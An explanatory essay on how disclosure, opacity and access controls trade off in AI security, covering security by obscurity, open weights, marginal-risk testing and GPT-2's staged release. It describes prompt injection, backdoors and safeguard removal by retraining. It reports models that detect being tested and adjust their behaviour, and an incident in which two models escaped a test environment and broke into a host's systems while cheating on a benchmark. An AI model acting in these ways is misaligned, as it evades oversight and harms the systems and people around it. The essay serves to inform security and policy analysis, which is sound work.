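# Transparency versus security in AI systems: disclosure, opacity and access controls

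## What can be disclosed or hidden, and which threats are at stake

Transparency and security conflict in AI because the same information about a system can help both the people who check it and the people who attack it. Disclosure means giving information about an AI system to people outside the organisation that runs it. Opacity is the opposite, where outsiders cannot see how the system works, either because the owner keeps this secret or because it is hard to understand. Controlled access lies between the two, with the owner giving some people limited use or knowledge of the system under conditions.

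Computer security specialists have argued for decades over "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it, and most came to distrust it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) points out that AI companies now use similar reasoning to justify keeping their models secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) uses the security field's experience to derive principles for deciding "what to disclose to whom", and adds that these principles do not require publishing every last detail. An argument for or against openness therefore needs to specify the information, who would get it and what danger is at issue.

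### What an owner can disclose, and to whom

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The code that trains and runs the model is separate, as is the training data, which is the text, images or records the model learned from. An organisation that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's text. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Some come from training, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, while others are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

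An owner can publish or withhold the parts of a system and also knowledge about it, including test results, known flaws, and research findings on how similar systems fail. Each of these can also be disclosed in part. A company can publish a test score but not the questions, or announce that it runs a filter without describing what the filter detects. Hall and colleagues see little consensus on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient for transparency.

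An order to disclose a system ends secrecy but does not make the system easier to understand. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because of a trade-secret claim, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the maker handed it over. Rost contrasts it with the most capable current models, which can detect that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. For these models, Rost argues, even full access to weights and training logs does not restore oversight. Rost's wider pattern is only a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases, but the contrast with COMPAS does not depend on those ratings.

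An owner can disclose information to everyone, to vetted users whose identity and purpose it has checked, to auditors or regulators, or to no one. Auditors and regulators examine the system on other people's behalf and may have to keep much of what they see confidential. The owner can also choose when to disclose, which matters most for flaws. Full disclosure immediately publishes everything about an attack, while coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately first and publishing it after allowing time for a fix. Release to everyone is the only option an owner cannot reverse, because files that others have downloaded cannot be recalled.

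### Four threats in an invented city

Suppose a city receives 900 applications a year for community grants and can pay for 100. A language model reads and ranks the applications, and staff fund projects from the top of the list down. The system prompt lists the ranking criteria: the number of residents served, a realistic budget and a record of finishing earlier projects. A filter screens the applications for text that looks like an instruction to the model. Four people try to exploit this system.

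One applicant plants an instruction in her form for the model to rank her first. She has studied the city's process and tried several wordings to get past the filter. This is a targeted attack, one fitted to a particular system by someone who has studied or probed it.

Another applicant games the rules instead of planting anything, which means he raises his score without improving what the score should measure. He has learned that the model rewards the number of residents served, so he rewrites his proposal to count everyone who might walk past the project, but leaves the project itself unchanged. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), from OWASP, a project that publishes security guidance for software developers, gives a related example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans. People who learn these limits can look for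 ways around them.

An official at city hall secretly adds a line to the system prompt that favours applications from one district. This is manipulation, which means covertly steering what a system does against the interests of those who rely on it. Outsiders can manipulate a system too, as with the planted sentence, but the people who build or run it pose a separate threat because they already control it and do not have to get past its defences.

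Finally, a thief copies the model's weights from the city's supplier. The thief can sell the copy, run it without the filter, or retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and then use it for purposes unrelated to grants. Besides the supplier's loss, the threat is misuse of the model's abilities. Misuse can also happen without theft, because ordinary users can attempt it through the normal interface and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

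Both applicants and the thief do better the more they know about the system. The official does better the less everyone else knows.

### Types of attack, and the access behind them

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a grant form. The attack works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the third party's text joined together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, calls this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from hostile text that the user types.

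A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an engineer at the city's supplier could train the model to rank any form highly if it contains a certain odd phrase. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, as NIST notes, or users would grow suspicious.

Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can see. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and inner workings, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but not its weights. In its taxonomy, NIST treats white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, and calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer has.

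A transfer attack narrows the gap between these positions. The attacker develops an attack on a model he can see inside, then uses it on one he cannot. This often works because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes, according to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018). Our two applicants could develop their attack on an open-weight model at home, and the city's secrecy about its own weights would not stop them. The city's exposure therefore depends partly on what other organisations have published.

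NIST also separates what attackers know from what they control. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or outside material that the model reads. In the example, each applicant controls one form, the official controls the system prompt, and the supplier's engineer controls the weights. Publishing a document about the system changes what all these people know, but not who can edit the prompt.

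### Design and key

The standard rule for deciding what may stay secret comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as worded in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". In the modern version, the security of a cipher system must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

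The design of a cipher is its method, and the key is a small piece of information that selects one of the many ways to run it. In a simple substitution cipher, the design is the rule "replace each letter with another letter", and the key is the list of which letter replaces which. There are 26! such lists, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for treating the design and the key differently. Many people in an army must handle the code books and devices, so the enemy may capture a set in any engagement, and the army cannot quickly replace them all. His third principle is therefore that correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume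 that the enemy knows the design, but they need not publish it.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, wrote in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that "we shall assume that the enemy knows the system being used", an assumption now called Shannon's maxim. He gave two replies to the objection that the enemy often does not know the system. First, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, because users must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually. Second, uncertainty about the method can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three ciphers produced a message, the choice of cipher is one more thing to guess. On this view, hiding the design adds some protection, but usually not much, since three possibilities are very few beside the 26! possible keys of a simple substitution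 cipher.

In Shannon's account, the rightful receiver differs from the enemy only in knowing the key. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy. What would the key be in an AI system?

Kerckhoffs's principle applies easily to the ordinary software around a model, which has real keys such as passwords and access tokens. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the system prompt is part of the design, although, like a key, it is short and the operator can change it in minutes. OWASP's guidance is that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control, and that credentials belong somewhere else. Attackers who never see the exact wording can still work out many of its restrictions by using the application and watching the responses. OWASP's 2026 list widens the entry to "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions and policy text, according to SC Media's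 *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The advice is still to assume that someone will discover this material and never to make it the only control.

The weights are a harder case. Like a cryptographic key, they are secret numbers that determine which of many possible functions a given architecture computes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares learning a model's weights from its answers to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages, sees them encrypted and works out the key. Resistance is harder to achieve in models because developers design them mainly to be accurate, whereas cryptographers design ciphers to withstand such attacks.

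A more basic difference is what the attacker needs to succeed. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, point out that a codebreaker needs the exact key, while a model thief can often make do with an approximate copy. They simulated an eavesdropper who measures the power use of the chip that runs a model. Even with noise-free measurements, recovering the exact weights was close to impossible for all but trivial models. Making a copy with similar accuracy took orders of magnitude fewer measurements, but this also failed with realistic noise. The result is reassuring for this one route of theft, but keeping the exact weights safe still protects a model less than keeping the key safe protects a cipher.

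Weights are also harder to replace than keys. A compromised key is easy to change, and the old one then cannot open new messages. New weights require another round of training, and the stolen copy still works. Weights are part of the design, because they determine how the system behaves and where it errs, but they are also a valuable asset, produced with costly data, computing and expertise. They therefore cannot be "stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", because the theft itself harms their owner. Kerckhoffs's principle can still apply to part of the problem. The city can ask that its ranking stay sound even against an applicant who has read the weights, but not that the supplier keep exclusive control of them after they are published.

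*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* recommends planning for the model to leak, since an insider could pass it on, or someone with a device that runs it could recover it from the software. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) protected a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, with a transformation that depends on a secret key. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and sees every output. Their defence does not address an attacker who can look inside the secret component, such as a thief who takes the whole system. The alternative is structural protection, a limit built into how a system is put together or governed, which needs no secret.

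### Which disclosure helps the city

The table applies these distinctions to the four people in the example. Its entries are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The entry on the filter is disputed because an applicant who can submit many forms may learn what the filter misses without any help from the city.

| Who | Threat | Disclosure that helps the city | Disclosure that hurts the city |
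|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who plants instructions | Targeted attack | Flaws reported privately to the city and its supplier; published research on prompt injection | Unfixed flaws and filter details, released to everyone |
| Applicant who writes to the rules | Gaming | Broad criteria, released to every applicant | Exact scoring rules and thresholds |
| Official who tilts the system prompt | Manipulation | The prompt in use and a log of its changes, shown to the public or an independent auditor | None; secrecy protects the official |
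| Thief who copies the model | Misuse | Results of security checks, shown to an auditor | The weights, released to anyone |

If the city publishes the full system prompt, residents can see the line that favours one district, but applicants can also see exactly what to write. An auditor with the full text and the change log could catch the official without revealing the prompt to applicants, provided that the official does not choose the auditor or supply the log. This check would miss a backdoor in the weights, because the prompt would look fair.

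## The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders find flaws that owners miss, and that designers work more carefully when they expect other people to look. Hall and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They concede, as Shannon did, that hiding a well-built system adds some protection, because attackers must first work out its design. A perfect system would be equally safe whether published or hidden, but nobody knows how to build one.

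They still advise against relying on secrecy. A company that treats secrecy as its main protection can feel safer than it is, and it has little to fall back on once the design leaks. Secrecy also harms design more slowly and indirectly, because outsiders cannot report flaws in a system they cannot examine, and designers elsewhere repeat mistakes that nobody told them about. A hidden flaw also remains in the system, where an attacker may find it before any researcher does.

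### The record in computer security

Much of the evidence comes from encryption. In *Open Source and Security*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) explained why insecure products can pass every ordinary test. A program can encrypt and decrypt correctly, never crash, and still be easy to break. Only experts can tell whether it is secure, after years of study, and they will spend that time only if they can publish papers about the design.

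US mobile phone companies designed their own secret encryption methods. Several of these leaked over the years, and cryptographers then broke them. Microsoft developed a protocol for private network connections in-house, and every component it invented was badly flawed. Bruce Schneier's company described the flaws in 1998, after Microsoft had published the protocol. Microsoft quickly issued fixes, and a second outside review found the protocol improved but still flawed. Schneier chose these cases to make a point, and a secret design that held up would have given him nothing to report.

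Schneier says the argument holds only if someone examines the published code, which publication does not guarantee, and if the people responsible fix flaws promptly once someone finds them. Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* describes a case where the first condition failed. Everyone who used Mailman, a program for running email lists, apparently assumed that somebody else had audited its code, and nobody had. Wide Open (1999), a magazine from the open-source company Red Hat, suggested that even hundreds of readers may not be enough. It described security holes that survived in widely read programs, where attackers had used the same published code to write their exploits.

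### Lessons for AI

Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the threat model, a written statement of which attackers a system should withstand and under what conditions. They especially want developers to state what the system does *not* protect against, which they find AI research has explored less than what it does. The city's supplier might state, for instance, that it never tested its filter against someone who submits dozens of forms, so the city would know to limit each applicant to one.

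Publishing assumptions also helps when one turns out to be false. Researchers who broke SIDH, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, could immediately show that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, with a public record for each system that states which uses are out of scope and gives an identifier to each safety flaw that has been fixed.

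Another argument for disclosure is the "many eyes" theory, which programmers sum up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Companies apply it by paying outsiders who report flaws, and NIST applies it by running public competitions in which anyone may attack proposed encryption standards. Hall and colleagues favour coordinated disclosure over publishing everything immediately.

Software companies once responded to security researchers with lawsuits and attacks on their reputations, and some still do. Advocates of disclosure see AI companies repeating this early stage in the history of software security. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to redact parts of their findings.

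Hall and colleagues also answer the objection that ordinary people could not understand the disclosed information. Most people cannot assess a bridge or a drug, so they rely on engineering certificates and clinical trials, which Hall and colleagues call public trust mechanisms. They think AI needs such mechanisms because customers rarely demand transparency, companies gain little by offering it, and people often cannot opt out of AI decisions. A grant applicant, for example, cannot choose which model ranks her form. However, this part of the argument supports inspection more than publication, because a certificate can protect people who never see the evidence behind it.

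### What anonymised data taught

Their case study is anonymisation, which means trying to remove identities from personal data while keeping the data useful. Organisations trusted the available techniques and posted "anonymised" census data, Netflix viewing histories and student records online. Researchers then showed they could identify people in such data. Latanya Sweeney, for example, re-identified US medical records from dates of birth, gender and postal codes. Experts had voiced doubts years earlier, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after seeing successful attacks.

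The published attacks also led to better theory. Cynthia Dwork and other researchers developed differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Data owners can therefore calculate how much accuracy they give up for a given level of privacy.

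In this history, publishing the attacks improved practice throughout the field, but publishing the data exposed people in a way nobody could undo. It is therefore good evidence for disclosing flaws in a method, and much weaker evidence for releasing an asset such as a model's weights, which the owner cannot recall either.

### Where AI differs from earlier security problems

Hall and colleagues list several ways the comparison with security fails. Security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but a trained model mixes the two. Disclosing the model may therefore expose people whose data went into it. The mixing also makes it harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw. If a model can reproduce private letters from its training data, the person who discovers this might notify the developer, the owner of the letters or the people who wrote them, and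 their interests may conflict.

Disclosure can also make an AI system perform worse. Developers train and judge models by metrics, numerical scores that stand in for a real goal, and people who know the metric can game it, as the applicant who inflated his count of residents did. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent to this problem in security research. They still see important benefits in publishing metrics, because an outsider who checks a system for bias without knowing what it optimises gets an incomplete picture.

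In discussing misuse, Hall and colleagues compare AI with encrypted messaging and the anonymous browsing network Tor. Criminals use these tools, but they also protect dissidents and journalists, and security researchers overwhelmingly supported their development. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited. It is weakest for a model that can help someone carry out an attack, since encryption mostly hides what people do.

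### The argument for open weights

Releasing a model's weights discloses much more than publishing its flaws or test results, and supporters make a separate case for it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July from a large group of companies, opposes restrictions on open-weight models. The companies accept that a developer loses control of the weights after release, but argue that closed models can also fail and that outsiders may not be able to tell. They say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, whereas many independent teams can test and repair an open one. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

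*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Many of them stand to profit, so the length of the list is weak evidence for the argument. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia can sell chips to more customers if many small companies build AI, and that Anthropic, which did not sign, favours remedies that help companies that already have a lot of computing power. Researchers also make much the same case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says open-weight models distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier, but it also calls their risks fundamentally hard to manage.

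An incident in July 2026 lends some support to the point about defenders. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. A defender who runs an open-weight model does not depend on another company's rules on acceptable use. A closed-model company could also solve this problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

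The argument about control also applies to ordinary users. The city's supplier could alter or withdraw a closed model at any time, but with the weights the city could keep running the version it had tested. It could also adapt the model to its own needs, whereas the maker of a closed model would alone decide what behaviour is acceptable. The claim about single points of failure is weaker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if a few open models underlie most applications, a flaw in one spreads to all the products built on it. Publishing weights protects against shared failure only if people choose different models or change them substantially.

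Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restrictions may push people towards unsupervised tools. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey suggests that people evade bans at work, but it is weak evidence about whether someone planning serious harm would find an equally good substitute for an unavailable open-weight model.

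### Many eyes on a file of numbers

The signatories of Microsoft's letter borrow the many-eyes argument from open-source software, but weights are very different from source code. A programmer who reads the code of a login page can find the line that lets strangers in and correct it. A large model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can yet read through them and find the ones that make the model favour applicants from one district. Hall and colleagues observe that people assess many deep-learning systems through black-box access alone. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal calculations, are trying to change this, but for most flaws, publishing weights does not yet let readers find and correct the problem as publishing code does.

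Supporters can reply that weights allow experiments. A residents' group with the city's model and system prompt could submit thousands of invented forms, identical except for the district, and compare the rankings. It could do this with a closed model too, if the supplier allowed that many queries and didn't change the model during the test. With the weights, the group needs no permission, and others can repeat the test on the same model years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes published experiments impossible to repeat. Safety filters also block some legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other.

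Some experiments require access to a model's weights. With them, researchers can trace which internal calculations produce an answer and, as *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes, mount stronger test attacks. They can also retrain the model to see what it does without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues explain that black-box tests show only that a model can behave at least as badly as its worst observed answer, while deliberately altering the weights gives a better estimate of how badly it could behave.

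These experiments take skill and computing power, so fewer people can do them than can read code. Tse and colleagues are reassured that the expense of running and retraining the largest open-weight models limits who can misuse them, but that expense also limits who can check them.

Weights also leave out much of what a checker would want to know. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to learn whether a model copied a bias from its data or amplified it, and to check whether a high test score only means the model had seen the questions. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for fully open models for this reason. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* replies that most users can audit and adapt a model without being able to rebuild it. That is fair for a company choosing a product, but it does not help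 a researcher trace a fault to its source.

Schneier's condition that flaws be fixed promptly is harder to meet with open-weight models. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each business that built on the old one must decide to switch. Open-source software has the same problem, but a user who installs the fix is protected. A corrected model doesn't stop misuse, because an attacker can keep using the old copy.

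### The marginal-risk test

Critics of open weights often show that a model can help with something harmful. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is not enough, because the harm may be just as easy without the model. They proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists, such as web search or closed models. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
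2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right, but on their own they did not show that open weights had made misuse worse. An incomplete study does not show that a release is safe, either.

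In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically. They knew of no proven case of criminals succeeding with an open model, attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the new models too. But they found considerable marginal risk for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. People without technical skills could use models tuned to depict a specific person, some of these models ran on a phone, and victims had already suffered documented harm.

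The finding on vulnerabilities assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that progress in AI would not greatly favour attackers. By 2026 those assumptions needed fresh evidence. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK government's AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber ability between leading closed and open-weight models had shrunk during the year. A narrower gap affects the test in two ways. An open model adds little ability if criminals can already use an equally good closed one, but with an open model there is no company that might notice them and cut them off.

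Even so, closed models are not necessarily secure. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service to undo the safety training of one of its closed models, with ten examples and for less than $0.20.

Tse and colleagues now use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. A model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. They add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

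Tse and colleagues also identify a weakness in applying the test one release at a time. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can compound. If every release added 5% to the existing risk, for example, no single release would look alarming, but after ten the risk would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). They therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Measuring each release against a fixed date, as well as against the latest rival, would show the total increase.

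The test also cannot determine whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept.

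## The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy argue that some information helps attackers more than defenders, and that an owner who publishes too early cannot take the information back. Their argument does not require a hidden system to be unbreakable. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of AI research will, on balance, increase or reduce misuse. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as faster science and public oversight of laboratories, so research that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

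### What attackers gain from publication

Publishing does little harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. They may discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers or copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Researchers sometimes add that a rival group will soon publish the same result, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore both arguments and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule conflicts with the marginal-risk test, but it accounts for small increases in risk that add up.

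To use published research, attackers must also find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain everything needed, while others are useless without money, equipment and years of practice.

Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attack. An applicant who reads a description of what the city's filter detects learns what to avoid. But knowledge that helps an attack does not always help defence. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

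Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Less capable attackers cannot use it, and the most capable would have worked it out themselves. Arguing that a hostile government could do the research anyway is therefore a weak defence of publication, because many other attackers could not.

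Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researcher includes in it. A new scientific idea helps people who were almost expert enough to think of it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A ready-to-run attack program helps even people with almost no skill.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may already know what a disclosure would tell them. A warning is valuable if it reveals a hidden flaw, but adds little if the possible misuse is obvious. Its value also depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily that solution can spread.

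Software flaws are easier to fix than flaws in physical locks. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to replace the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of computer security, the field he worked in. In biology there may be no remedy, since scientists have never made a vaccine for some viruses, including HIV.

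Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the lock problem. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits instead of errors in code. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Telling the public to be suspicious may also lead people to stop believing true messages.

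Detectors offer only partial protection against AI-generated material. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every phone call for a fake voice would require surveillance and would flag some genuine callers. The defenders are often large platforms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and might well have made the same discovery without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

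This argument for secrecy is based on reasoning rather than measured outcomes, and its strength varies with the type of misuse. It is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch them, but at least as strong for a model that helps someone make a dangerous biological virus.

### GPT-2, a model released in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people might use the full model for malicious purposes such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It also withheld the training code and the full dataset, as the digital-rights group EFF noted.

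The company then released larger versions over nine months, going from 124 million weights in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

Some research made OpenAI more cautious about releasing GPT-2. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the version released in August scored 6.72. OpenAI considered the difference small and took it as a reason to release the full model.

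Detection was still a problem. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own caught only about 95% of the full model's texts. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million genuine posts. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help people evade it.

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size copy. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, soon did. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reasoned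 that OpenAI's strategy could work only if the model was hard to copy, and that if two students could copy it, so could many others. The dataset they built to get around OpenAI's secrecy was still getting almost 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Cohen also argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes both.

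Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) accepted secrecy for destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, since knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies, however, lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin's censors had exploited people's trust in photographs, but photo editing did little damage after Photoshop made it familiar. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

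Shevlane and Dafoe observed that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their ideas from computer security. Gokaslan told them that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, while OpenAI was waiting many months. That month gives a company time to write a patch, but there was no similar fix for readers who believed a fake article.

### What happened after the release

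When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, showing that misuse was possible.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it made the predictions, reviewed them five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses the company had listed did occur, but mostly with much better systems and, so far, with less effect than expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money. OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, but abuse mostly spread once simple interfaces let anyone use the technology easily. With its later models, OpenAI similarly found spam for dubious medical products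 and racist role-play, which had featured less in its forecasts than political influence operations.

Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Clark estimates that training such a model cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, and concludes that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. The falling price shows that secrecy about any one model will not last. But a delay can still help if defenders can use the time, and each new generation of the most capable models is expensive when it first appears.

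OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as unusually cautious for the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected to this account (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it. He worried that under the new account, only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify caution. The record supports Clark on the timing of the harms, but it does not show that waiting was a mistake, because much of the reassuring evidence came from research done during the wait.

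### Releases that nobody can undo

OpenAI could release the model in stages because it still controlled the full version. A developer that withholds weights can publish them later, but once it has published them, it can no longer close an abuser's account, improve a filter or withdraw the model. Uncertainty about a model's dangers is therefore a reason to wait, provided someone uses the time to study them.

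A staged release depends on keeping the model's weights secure between stages. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it published the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which also says that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

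Safeguards offer little protection after a model's weights are released, because the person who might misuse the model now controls them. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the filter and train the model to stop refusing. Refusal training usually teaches a model to hold back what it knows but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so an attacker only needs to change the model's behaviour, which takes far less data and computing than teaching it the subject. In the experiment that Gomes cites, ten examples undid the safety training of an OpenAI model. OpenAI could restrict its retraining service afterwards, but nobody has that kind of control over a downloaded model.

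Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by retraining the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

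The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find and the attacker lacks the resources for extensive retraining. It also works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. Most users would not notice if a developer removed papers on dangerous viruses, but removing everything that helps a model attack software would also make it worse at programming. The tested models were small by 2026 standards, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from related science.

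### Secret rules and secret tests

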